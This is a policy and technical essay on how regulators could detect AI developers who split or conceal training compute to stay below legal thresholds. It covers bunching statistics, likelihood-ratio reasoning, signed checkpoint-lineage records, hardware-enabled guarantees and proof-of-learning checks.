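Seferis and Fist's definition of structuring covers developers who "split or modify" workloads to avoid regulation. Taken literally, this includes a developer who planned a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, read the EU's rules and trained one of 9 × 10^24 instead. But this developer has hidden nothing, since no larger model exists and anyone who asks for the total will get the right figure. Every threshold leaves developers this choice, and if the smaller model is less risky, the rule has done some good.

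The case is different when a developer trains the larger model but presents it as two models of 6 × 10^24 operations each. The definition therefore needs to say that the purpose of a split matters only if the combined work exceeds the limit.

| | The regulator knows the true total | The regulator doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Total below the limit | Lawful, whatever the reason for the size | No limit crossed, though the secrecy may raise questions |
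| Total above the limit | The duties apply (or, under a ban, the developer is openly in breach) | Structuring if someone split the work to avoid the rule, otherwise a mistake |

Some developers will use the counting rules to their advantage. For example, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company can lower a student model's compute total by making its synthetic data public. If the company does this openly, the Commission can change the guidelines, but it can't punish the company for concealment. A company that denies having a teacher model, however, is hiding information the Commission needs.

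### Design and cost

Engineers can judge whether a split would have made sense without the rule. Splitting usually costs money. For example, at $2 an hour per chip, leaving 5,000 H100s idle for a week between two jobs costs about $1.7 million. A developer who left healthy, available machines idle should be able to explain what it gained by doing so.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends similar "sanity checks", which compare what an organisation says it did with its aims and incentives. Its example is an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The paper treats these checks as a supplement to stronger methods, because a careful evader can prepare a plausible story.

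The usual innocent explanation for a wasteful design is poor engineering. Teams keep old software because nobody has time to replace it, and they misjudge how long a migration will take. It is therefore fairer to compare the design with the developer's earlier projects than with an ideal one. If a company has always trained in clumsy monthly blocks, even for models far below any compute limit, the limit probably isn't why it does so.

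Cloud companies can supply the dates, chip counts and prices, but usually only the developer knows which alternatives it rejected. The European Commission can demand documents about those alternatives under the AI Act.

### Breaks and totals near a limit

Ordinary administration can produce a series of equal jobs that all end just below a limit, though random failures seldom do. A cloud company might cap each account at the reporting threshold to avoid paperwork, so every customer who reached the cap would stop at the same point. Budgets, like thresholds, also tend to be round numbers. According to Epoch AI, Inflection reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which it announced in 2023, before the AI Act made that figure a legal threshold.

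Jobs that stop just below the limit are stronger evidence of deliberate splitting if their size changes when the limit does. Suppose the jobs behind one model each stop at about 9 × 10^24 FLOP while the limit is 10^25, and those behind the next model stop at 4.5 × 10^24 after the regulator halves the limit. Habit wouldn't explain the change, although a provider's cap on job size still might. If the total compute for each model falls in the same way, the developer may be training smaller models. A regulator could make these comparisons if it kept several years of job reports from cloud companies.

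### Bunching analysis

Economists have a method for detecting responses to a limit across many people or companies. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews its use in taxation, where it began, and in other areas, including regulation. If a tax starts at an income of $50,000, more people than expected may report slightly less than that. To measure the excess, an economist counts the people in narrow income bands, fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the limit, and extends the curve across the gap. The curve gives an estimate of how many people would have been just under the limit without the tax:

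excess = observed number − expected number

If crossing the limit brings a sudden cost, as a compute threshold does, there should also be a shortage of cases just above it.

Tax authorities have millions of returns to work with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, of which two were above 10^26. That leaves 28 in the tenfold range between. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the same density continued below the threshold, the expected number between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 would be

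28 × log₁₀(10^25 / (8 × 10^24)) ≈ 28 × 0.097 ≈ 2.7

or about three. Such small counts vary a lot by chance. With three expected, there would be six or more about 8% of the time even if nobody was responding to the rule. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore have to wait for seven. Now suppose three more developers deliberately stayed in that band. The count would reach seven only 35% of the time, so the analyst would usually miss them. With ten times as many models and ten times as many avoiders, the test would almost never fail.

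Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, found a similar problem in simulations of a tax whose rate rises at a threshold. When an average of two people moved to the threshold, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true strength of the response only 85% to 87% of the time. When the average was 0.2 people, they did so less than 20% of the time, even in samples of 20,000. Huang also proves that two populations that respond differently to the tax can produce identical data. More of the same data can't distinguish them, because nobody can observe what people near the threshold would have done without the threshold.

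For AI models, the compute totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that are probably below that level. Where developers publish too little, it estimates compute from test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, while the band in the example is only a factor of 1.25 wide. In one check, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

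The method may become more useful as the number of models grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But even a clear excess wouldn't identify an offender. If seven models appeared where three were expected, about four would be there because of the rule, and all four could be smaller models that developers had reported honestly.

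### Anthropic's low totals

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some were well below 10^26. A follow-up post clarified that the totals include post-training, meaning everything after pre-training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

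These models are below California's threshold, so someone looking only at the totals might suspect that Anthropic arranged its training to avoid SB 53. McCandlish's simpler explanation was that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has also recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which it expects would affect its own models more than most competitors'. That is an odd request from a company trying to stay below 10^26, though supporting a proposal is easy. The statement contains no evidence that Anthropic split or hid any training.

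A total below 10^26 FLOP could result from efficient training, a decision to build a smaller model, or a failure to declare some of the compute. The total alone doesn't help an investigator choose between these explanations. For example, Willison (2025) quotes the academic Ethan Mollick, who reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

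Outsiders had often guessed higher. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov reported an earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, which Nesov lowered after the announcement. Nesov also pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models being above 10^26 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could check a developer's compute report by estimating the model's training compute from its performance. If the developer has unusually good algorithms, this estimate will be too high and a truthful report will look false. Before treating the gap as concealment, an inspector should ask for the small trial runs in which the developer measured its compute savings.

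### Accounts, owners and countries

If a developer changes accounts halfway through a training run, its cloud provider may not add the jobs together. The connection is even harder to find if the owner or country also changes. But companies make these changes for many reasons unrelated to evasion, such as an acquisition, a tax arrangement, a data-protection law or free credits from a second provider.

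A change is more suspicious if all it did was separate the records. Suppose a new company has no products or staff, was set up just after the first estimate showed that the run would exceed a limit, and rents chips only for the second half of the run. If the original developer pays the company's bills and supplies the checkpoint, the company has no obvious purpose other than separating the records.

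Cloud companies could collect much of this evidence when they check who their customers are. Erben and colleagues suggest these checks could cover a customer's corporate structure, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it) and its purpose for using the compute. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from other governments. It would be simpler for developers to ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them voluntarily. This would help honest developers clear up a misunderstanding, but a refusal would prove little because the records may contain trade secrets.

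### Plans and messages

Documents written before a training run are usually the best evidence of why the developer split it. In the typical timeline Erben and colleagues describe, developers plan the chips and buildings 3 to 12 months before training, design the model 1 to 3 months before, run small experiments 2 to 6 weeks before, and commit the chips in the last two weeks. By then, they should have written down the expected duration, chip utilisation and hardware failure rate.

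An investigator can compare successive versions of the training plan. If the plan changed from one run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to two runs of 6 × 10^24 with the same data and chips ten days before the start, messages from those ten days may explain why. If the split was already in the plan six months earlier because a lease was due to end, the developer has a good explanation. The expected failure rate also helps, because it shows how many interruptions the engineers had planned for.

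Under the AI Act, developers are expected to compare their estimated compute with the 10^25 threshold, so honest plans will mention it repeatedly, and a mention alone isn't incriminating. A message like "This takes us past 10^25, so we need to notify Brussels" is evidence of compliance, while "Keep both halves under, and nobody will add them up" is close to an admission of deliberate evasion. Most messages will be less clear than these examples.

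Internal evidence may be ambiguous even to an investigator with full access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the company's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check METR's interpretation, because Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from the public version. A regulator investigating motives would have the same difficulty interpreting evidence, and the company would be less cooperative.

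Regulators usually ask for such documents after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give outside evaluators continuing access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as how the company allocates its compute, and could see a budget before anyone had a reason to rewrite it.

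### Staff and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. On projects this large, most contributors would not know why a run was split, and an engineer who resumed it from a checkpoint may sincerely believe that a lease had ended. The people most likely to know are the managers who made the decision and the finance, legal and procurement staff who dealt with the contracts.

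Employees can help inspectors even if they don't suspect anything. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors show employees the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work and ask whether they are correct. A data engineer who reads that the second run trained a new model might reply that it continued through the data from where the first run stopped.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that documents don't record, such as an instruction given only in conversation. They can also be mistaken, hold a grudge or want a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and awarded $600 million in 2023. Baker and colleagues suggest discouraging invented accusations by paying only when independent evidence confirms the report. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.

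### False or changing answers

Regulators can also ask the developer why it split the work. A false answer may show that somebody knew the true reason and wanted to hide it. It is the strongest evidence when the explanation changes each time regulators find a record that contradicts it. For example, a developer might first blame a hardware failure. When it learns that regulators have the error logs, it says the lease had ended, and when the provider produces the lease, it blames the price.

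But companies also give inconsistent answers because the first person to reply didn't know, or because a break had several causes. A developer may withhold an answer to protect a trade secret, or lie to hide an embarrassing mistake. Honest compute figures can also differ. Erben and colleagues note that estimates from the hardware and design formulas can differ by up to a factor of two, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. An investigator should show the developer the records and let it correct its answer before drawing a conclusion. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading information, so the Commission may be able to punish a false answer without proving why the run was split.

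### Combining the evidence

Each of these findings is usually too weak to decide a case alone. A likelihood ratio measures how much a finding should change an investigator's mind:

likelihood ratio = chance of the finding if the developer is structuring / chance of the finding if the developer is honest

A ratio of 1 means the finding is useless, and a ratio below 1 favours the developer. To combine independent findings, the investigator multiplies the prior odds by each finding's ratio.

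Suppose one customer in 100 is structuring, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. The investigator finds that a developer changed accounts for no apparent technical reason, and assigns this a ratio of 5. A job also stopped just below the limit, with a ratio of 10. If the two findings are independent,

(1/99) × 5 × 10 = 50/99

Odds of 50 to 99 correspond to a probability of 50/149, or about 34%. Both findings are evidence of structuring, but the developer is still probably honest.

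These ratios are assumptions, because nobody has a collection of proven cases to measure them from. If the true ratios were 2 and 4, the probability would be about 7%. If they were 10 and 20, it would be 67%. An investigator should therefore try a range of values and check whether the conclusion changes.

The calculation must also include evidence in the developer's favour. Suppose a search of the company's messages would find incriminating ones in 60% of structuring cases and 1% of honest ones. If the search finds none, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4, and the probability of structuring falls from 34% to 17%.

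### When findings overlap

Multiplying the ratios exaggerates the result if the findings have a common cause. Suppose the cloud company caps accounts at the reporting limit without the investigator knowing, and 3% of honest customers reach the cap and open a second account. Each of these customers produces both findings.

| Finding | Structuring developers | Honest developers | Likelihood ratio |
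|---|---|---|---|
| Account changed | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Job stopped just below the limit | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Both, if independent | 25% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Both, given the cap | 25% | 3% | 8.3 |

The ratios for the separate findings haven't changed, but their combined ratio is 8.3 instead of 50. The odds become 8.3 to 99, so the probability that the developer is structuring drops from 34% to just under 8%. Asking the cloud company whether it caps accounts could therefore be more useful than finding another suspicious job.

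A detector's flag can lead to the same error. The flag already raises the odds of deliberate splitting above the base rate, so an investigator who starts from those higher odds and then treats the pattern that triggered the flag as new evidence counts that pattern twice.

Sources of testimony can also overlap, because they depend on what staff know. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes and interviews. If only five loyal managers know why a run was split, both may find nothing, and the silence of 500 other employees is little evidence of innocence.

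### Mixed motives

A developer may split a run both to save money and to avoid a rule. One way to judge such a case is to ask whether it would have split the run without the rule. Let B be the ordinary benefit of splitting, K the cost, and V the value to the developer of avoiding the rule. If the developer weighs only these, it splits the run when

B + V > K

If the other benefits of splitting the run were greater than the cost, the developer would have split it anyway. If they were less than the cost, avoiding the rule made the difference. In the earlier example of one run at two providers, lower prices easily covered the $300,000 cost of moving, so the move made sense even without the value of avoiding the rule. If the developer had saved only $200,000, something else had to be worth at least $100,000, which could have been avoiding the rule, better reliability or an earlier start. The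 investigator should use the prices and estimates the developer had at the time, since a move that lost money may have looked sensible in advance.

Under this test, developers who noticed a regulatory advantage are not evading the rules if they would have made the same decision without it. For example, a developer who would have moved the work for the lower price alone passes, even if they were glad to avoid a report. Under a per-model rule, however, that developer would still have had to report the model's total compute.

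Staff at the same company may also support a move for different reasons. The finance director might approve it because it is cheaper, and the head of policy because it keeps each job under the limit. The investigator then has to find out who made the decision and whether the company would have made the move even if it didn't keep each job under the limit.

### Documents written for an inspector

Once developers know that inspectors read planning documents, some will write them with inspectors in mind. A polished memo that lists only technical reasons might be a cover story, but careful companies also write such memos on their lawyers' advice. Signed technical records can help show when a document existed, but not whether its author was sincere.

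Documents that have a practical use besides serving as evidence deserve more weight. For example, a chip reservation commits the developer to pay, and the cloud company has its own copy of a price quotation. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up. They acknowledge that documents can be forged, but think forgery is harder if employees have a safe way to report it.

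Even these sources may fail inside a state programme. A government can give the order orally, tell each team only what it needs to know, and control the companies that hold the other copies. Baker and colleagues propose that all staff regularly spend the same length of time in a building the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who reported something. They are unsure whether this would work against a determined government, and expect testimony to become less useful as AI replaces some of the staff. Foreign inspectors might find all the parts of an undeclared run without ever learning who decided to split it or why.

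## Records that tie separate jobs to one model

If records show how a model's training jobs connect, an investigator can work out how much compute went into the model even without knowing why the developer split the run. The investigator starts from the finished model, traces every job and checkpoint it came from, and adds up their compute. This total doesn't depend on how many jobs or sites the developer used.

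### A signed record for each job

Lineage counting requires a way to recognise a checkpoint without looking inside it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, so a developer can hand over a checkpoint's hash without revealing the weights.

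When a job ends, the system that ran it writes a record with the hash of the starting checkpoint, the number of operations and the hash of the result. It then signs the record with a secret digital key, so that anyone can detect later changes. Suppose a developer trains a base model, makes two specialised versions of it and merges them. The records might look like this, with hashes shortened to four characters:

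| Job | Starting checkpoint | Operations (FLOP) | Resulting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base training | Random weights | 4 × 10^24 | 7f3a |
| 2. Further training on code | 7f3a | 2 × 10^24 | c41e |
| 3. Further training on mathematics | 7f3a | 2 × 10^24 | 09bd |
| 4. Merge | c41e and 09bd | Almost none | e852 |

To count the compute behind e852, a regulator looks for the record with that result, which is job 4. Its two starting checkpoints came from jobs 2 and 3, which both started from the result of job 1. Job 1 started from random weights, so the trace ends there.

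The same trace can exclude steps lost in a crash. If the system closes a record every time it saves a checkpoint, those steps lead to no checkpoint that a later job uses. The trace also skips abandoned training whose weights don't end up in the final model, though the log still lists those operations.

A useful record should also include hashes of the training data and settings, and the method of counting operations, since a counter on the chips includes the operations used to recompute activations. It should list any teacher model separately, so that the regulator can include or exclude the teacher's compute as the law requires.

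The signature is more credible if it comes from someone other than the developer. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype in which an engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings to a platform, which runs the job and produces a signed list of all inputs and outputs. Anyone checking the model later can upload a file and see whether its hash matches the signed one. The prototype signs everything with a single key that the platform holds, so its records are only as trustworthy as the platform's operator. A cloud company could sign the same kind of record for its customers and add the operation count that a compute rule needs.

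A developer who doesn't want to show anyone a full record can commit to it first and reveal parts later. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed doing this with a hash tree, which hashes items in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, until a single hash covers everything. The developer hands over that hash. Later, the verifier chooses some training steps, and the developer supplies the checkpoints and data for only those steps. Proving that one of 1,000 items belongs to the tree takes about ten hashes. If the regulator receives the top hash soon after training, the developer can't rewrite the record once an investigation begins.

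### Counting shared work once

Careless addition can turn good records into a false accusation. In the example above, the code model has 6 × 10^24 FLOP behind it, and so does the mathematics model. Someone who adds those two totals after the merge gets 12 × 10^24, which is over a limit of 10^25. But both totals include the base training. The developer's chips actually performed

4 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

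which is under the limit. The correct rule is to list every job in the lineage once, however many paths lead to it, and then add:

C = sum of c_j over all jobs j in A

where c_j is the compute of job j and A is the set of all the jobs that the trace finds.

Multi-site training would make the error far worse, because the sites perform a merge each time they average their weights. With two sites, adding their totals counts the earlier work twice after the first exchange, four times after the second and 1,024 times after the tenth. The calculated compute for a modest training run would soon exceed what all the chips in the world could perform.

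Avoiding double counting takes more information than a single total per model. If a company buys two models that each come with a certificate for 6 × 10^24 FLOP and merges them, it can't tell from the certificates whether they share an ancestor. Petrie and Aarne (2025) deal with this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by keeping a separate count of operations for each source. In their small example, simple addition gives 5,000 FLOP, but the true figure is 3,000. This method gives up some secrecy, because the counts reveal which models have a common history.

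### Hardware that keeps the record

Rival companies or governments may have no platform that they all trust to sign the records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the record-keeping into the hardware. The design, called flexHEG, is a form of verdict hardware.

A small "guarantee processor" sits between each AI chip and the outside world, in the same sealed enclosure as the chip, and can read the data and instructions that enter and leave. Whenever the chip produces an intermediate result, such as a gradient or part of a model's weights, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt for the operations that produced it. The next chip's guarantee processor checks the receipt and adds its own chip's work. The receipts lead back to the random starting weights, much like the job records above but in far greater detail.

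The processors simplify the receipts before anyone else sees them. They combine receipts for work on three chips, for example, into one receipt for the total, then replace the total with a statement that the model took less than a set amount, such as 10^25 FLOP. The regulator learns whether the developer kept to the limit, but the exact total, the weights and the data stay encrypted. Any model that leaves the protected system has a signed certificate attached.

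The same receipts can support a claim about what a developer has not done. If they account for everything a data centre's chips could have performed, no capacity remains for an undeclared run. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and the receipts cover 6.9 million. At 40% utilisation, the missing 300,000 chip-hours amount to

300,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP

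or about 4% of a 10^25 limit. The gap needs an explanation, but it can't contain a run over the limit.

Several parts of the design already exist, though mostly for other purposes.

| Part | What it would do | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and start-up checks | Prove which chip signed a receipt, and that it runs approved software | Nvidia's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, start-up checks and remote proof of its configuration |
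| Encryption | Protect weights and receipts between chips | The H100 can encrypt its link to the host computer, and many network cards encrypt traffic as it passes |
| Guarantee processor | Count operations and sign receipts | Open-source security designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, that engineers could extend |
| Sealed enclosure | Reveal or respond to tampering | Sensors and seals for smaller devices, which states could probably defeat |

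*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the H100's security features. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fast links to other chips would take computing work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

Deployment would be slow if manufacturers had to build everything into new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years for new designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for them to replace the old chips at the frontier. A modified network card could reach existing machines sooner. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Progress since then looks limited. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey, examined the related task of certifying which model and input produced each output. It found no company selling hardware that does this and concluded that such hardware still needed research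 and development.

Security is the largest doubt. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke Intel's security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protected computing. Faults in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Honest developers also worry that a tamper-detecting enclosure could make ordinary repairs look like an attack. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3.1, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have an interruption about every 30 days. Many of these faults wouldn't require opening the rack, but some would. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. Inspectors would also need a procedure for supervised repairs, or a developer who replaced a broken fan could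 be accused of tampering.

### Re-running samples of the training

A signed record can still be false, because the signature only protects against later changes. A verifier can check the record by repeating some of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted this idea to compute rules from "proof-of-learning", a method for proving who trained a model. The developer keeps a transcript of the training that includes the data, settings and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier picks a few segments, reruns each one from the checkpoint before it and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

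A few random segments can provide a lot of assurance. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 100 of 1,000 segments are false, checking 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the false segments and takes about 2% of the original compute. If only one is false, the chance falls to 2%.

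Other researchers soon produced false transcripts that passed the early versions. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks that take less compute, in a method called proof-of-training-data. One requires the developer to derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. This makes it extremely hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that would lead to the same model.

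The second check uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. For each piece of text, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on this text

at successive checkpoints. If the transcript is true, the figure should jump at the checkpoint that follows the training on that text, then slowly decline.

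Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The pattern appeared in both and was clearer in larger models. When the researchers joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights changed abruptly at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier text. Invented checkpoints between two real ones also failed the checks. Testing 1% of the data was enough, and the checks used about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any repeated segments.

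A compute regulator most needs to know whether the developer trained on more data than it declared, because more data means more compute. The memorisation check can't detect this, since the verifier doesn't have the undeclared text. When the researchers added 50% more text from the same source to one segment, or 5% from a different source, the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed the difference. The method would miss small additions, but this matters less for enforcing a compute limit than for finding a few dangerous documents, because a small addition hardly changes the total compute.

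The method could also help clear an honest developer. A developer suspected of presenting one large run as two models could let the verifier check that the second model started from random weights. But the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. A large part of the training history would therefore remain unchecked for a model like Cursor's Composer, whose later training took most of the compute.

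Chips also introduce small differences of their own. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and over thousands of steps the weights drift apart. A verifier therefore can't insist on an exact match. Choi and colleagues accept a repeated segment if

distance between the two results / average distance moved during the segment < ε

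where ε is a tolerance based on how much honest repeats differ. If ε is too small, ordinary rounding will look like a false record. If it is too large, real discrepancies will pass. ByteDance's engineers can repeat steps to the last bit, as described earlier, but they control the machines. An outside verifier would need similar hardware, which may be hard to obtain if the developer used its own chip design or has since retired the chips. An investigator should rule out a hardware difference before treating a failed match as evidence against the developer.

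The check also requires the developer to show the verifier its weights, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Later proposals would move the work to a small computing cluster that both sides guard, so that the developer can make sure no secrets leave and the verifier can make sure the chips do what they should. Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be hard to achieve between states, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for false data and code as an open research problem.

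### Records from outside the chips

Lineage records cover only the jobs that someone recorded. To learn whether any jobs are missing, a regulator needs a separate source of information about what the machines did.

One source of such records is the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all of this traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer stores the data behind them. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. By the sampling formula above, if 0.1% of the records were misreported, 3,200 random challenges would find at least one of them about 96% of the time, however much traffic there was.

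The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. The optical fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier passes through a simple splitter, so the developer can see that nothing else is leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave the recomputation step to other researchers.

If a checkpoint moved between two monitored data centres, the stored data could show that the same file left one and arrived at the other. This would help to prove that two jobs at different providers belong to one run. However, storing the data would be a heavy burden on honest multi-site training. Even with updates only every 100 steps, the developer of the earlier 70-billion-parameter model would have to store 140,000 GB of outgoing data for each site, and as much incoming data, until the verifier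 no longer needed it. The proposal deals mainly with traffic from chatbots and similar services, which is much lighter.

Fingerprints at the boundary also don't show what happened inside. Baker and colleagues combine several kinds of record to fill such gaps. Their six layers are security features in the chips, devices that sample traffic between machines, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should answer the same four questions:

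- Did the developer describe its declared work accurately?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did known data centres do any other work?
- Are there large data centres that nobody declared?

Lineage records help most with the first question and not at all with the fourth. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest answer, because a developer trying to break the rules would look for that weakness. Even precise operation counts are therefore of little use to a regulator who doesn't know where the chips are.

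A company's own database is the easiest of these records to create. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing work so that outsiders can check promises to slow down AI development. The database would list each research or training job's chip type, chip-hours, time period, responsible person, code and datasets, and link the job to any others it started. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify it.

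Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must check both that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their own scheme too weak to withstand a company determined to mislead. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even against such a company, but they haven't measured that figure in a real audit. In the version of the proposal on their organisation's blog, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

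Even if the 6% is right, it suits some rules much better than others. A company that ran 100,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Six per cent of that is 7.5 × 10^25, more than seven times the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The audit could show that the company used roughly a fifth of its compute for research, but it couldn't rule out an undeclared model above the threshold.

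The proposed log for research and training jobs also has no separate entry for the model. An auditor could see that two jobs used the same code and data, but not whether the second continued the first or started from scratch. Adding the hashes of the starting and resulting checkpoints would fix this with almost no extra work, and the database would then also record each model's lineage.

### Breaks in the chain

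Many models begin with weights that no monitored system produced. If Cursor's cloud provider had run a signing system, its first record for Composer would have shown a starting checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, with no history. The regulator could estimate the missing compute from the design formula and whatever the original developer had published, but should label the figure as an estimate. An error of a factor of two could put a model on the wrong side of a limit even if the company using it had done nothing wrong.

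Models that leave the system will also stop matching their certificates if someone trains them further or merges them on unmonitored chips. Petrie and colleagues think the gain would usually be no larger than the gain from using ten times more compute. They suggest cautious limits on which models may leave.

Ordinary file handling can also break a chain of records. Converting a checkpoint to a new format, or storing its numbers with fewer digits, changes the hash even though the model is practically the same. A laboratory that moved its run to a different type of cluster might therefore have two good sets of records that don't connect. It can prevent this by recording each conversion as its own small job, with the old and new hashes. Engineers will sometimes forget to do this, and backups fail, so a regulator also needs a fair way to handle missing records.

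The cost depends on how much a rule requires developers to keep. Hashes and operation counts take almost no space, but re-running samples requires the checkpoints. For the 166.7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, 1,000 full checkpoints would fill about 2 million GB. The same number for a 1-billion-parameter model would fill about 12,000 GB, so a small developer would probably find the staff time harder to afford than the storage.

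Baker and colleagues avoid most of this problem by covering only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, which a university group with 16 H100s could reach in about 18 days. For developers that size, it would be more reasonable for the cloud company to write and sign the records automatically, and for regulators to ask for checkpoints only when they found a discrepancy.

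None of these records would show why a developer made a decision. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can't observe malicious intent. In the earlier example of one run at two providers, the checkpoint's hash would connect the two halves without showing why the developer moved. But if the developer had sent each record to the regulator when the job finished, the regulator would have known the total all along, and the reason for the move would matter much less.

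## From a flag to a finding

Good records can show how much compute went into a model, but a regulator still needs a procedure for cases where records are missing or two figures disagree. Most flags will concern honest developers, so the procedure has to clear those developers quickly and still reach a decision about the rest. No compute rule yet has a complete procedure, though the EU guidelines, the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear safeguards contain useful parts.

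### Declaring the plan

If a developer declares its plan before training starts, the regulator can compare the logs with the plan. A move to a second cloud company in week six needs no explanation if the plan mentioned it, but looks suspicious if the regulator first learns of it through a detector.

The European Commission expects providers to document the assumptions behind their advance compute estimates, but they have to notify the Commission only if the estimate reaches the threshold. The Commission therefore gets no advance notice from developers who plan to finish just below the threshold, although they are the most likely to attract false suspicion. A short declaration at half the threshold would cover most of them.

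The declaration could also give the shortest and longest likely duration of the run, which Erben and colleagues expect a developer to know by the time it commits its chips. With a range, a run that takes longer than expected can still match the declared plan. For models in continuous training, which have no clear start date, Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer give notice when it commits to a training programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

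Developers should also report changes to the plan, but only those that affect the total or the links between jobs, such as a new site or a different base model. Reporting every restart would overwhelm the regulator. Because the largest clusters fail often, Erben and colleagues recommend accepting averages for the number of chips and their utilisation, along with the total running time. A change reported on the day it happens is better evidence than an explanation given after a flag, since the developer doesn't yet know what the regulator will ask.

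A dishonest developer could list so many possible sites and schedules that anything it did would match the plan. The declaration should therefore include a single best estimate as well as a range.

### An estimate near the limit

The EU's 30% margin applies to the figure the provider reports. If a developer reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total can lie anywhere between

0.7 × 0.9 × 10^25 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

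and

1.3 × 0.9 × 10^25 = 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP

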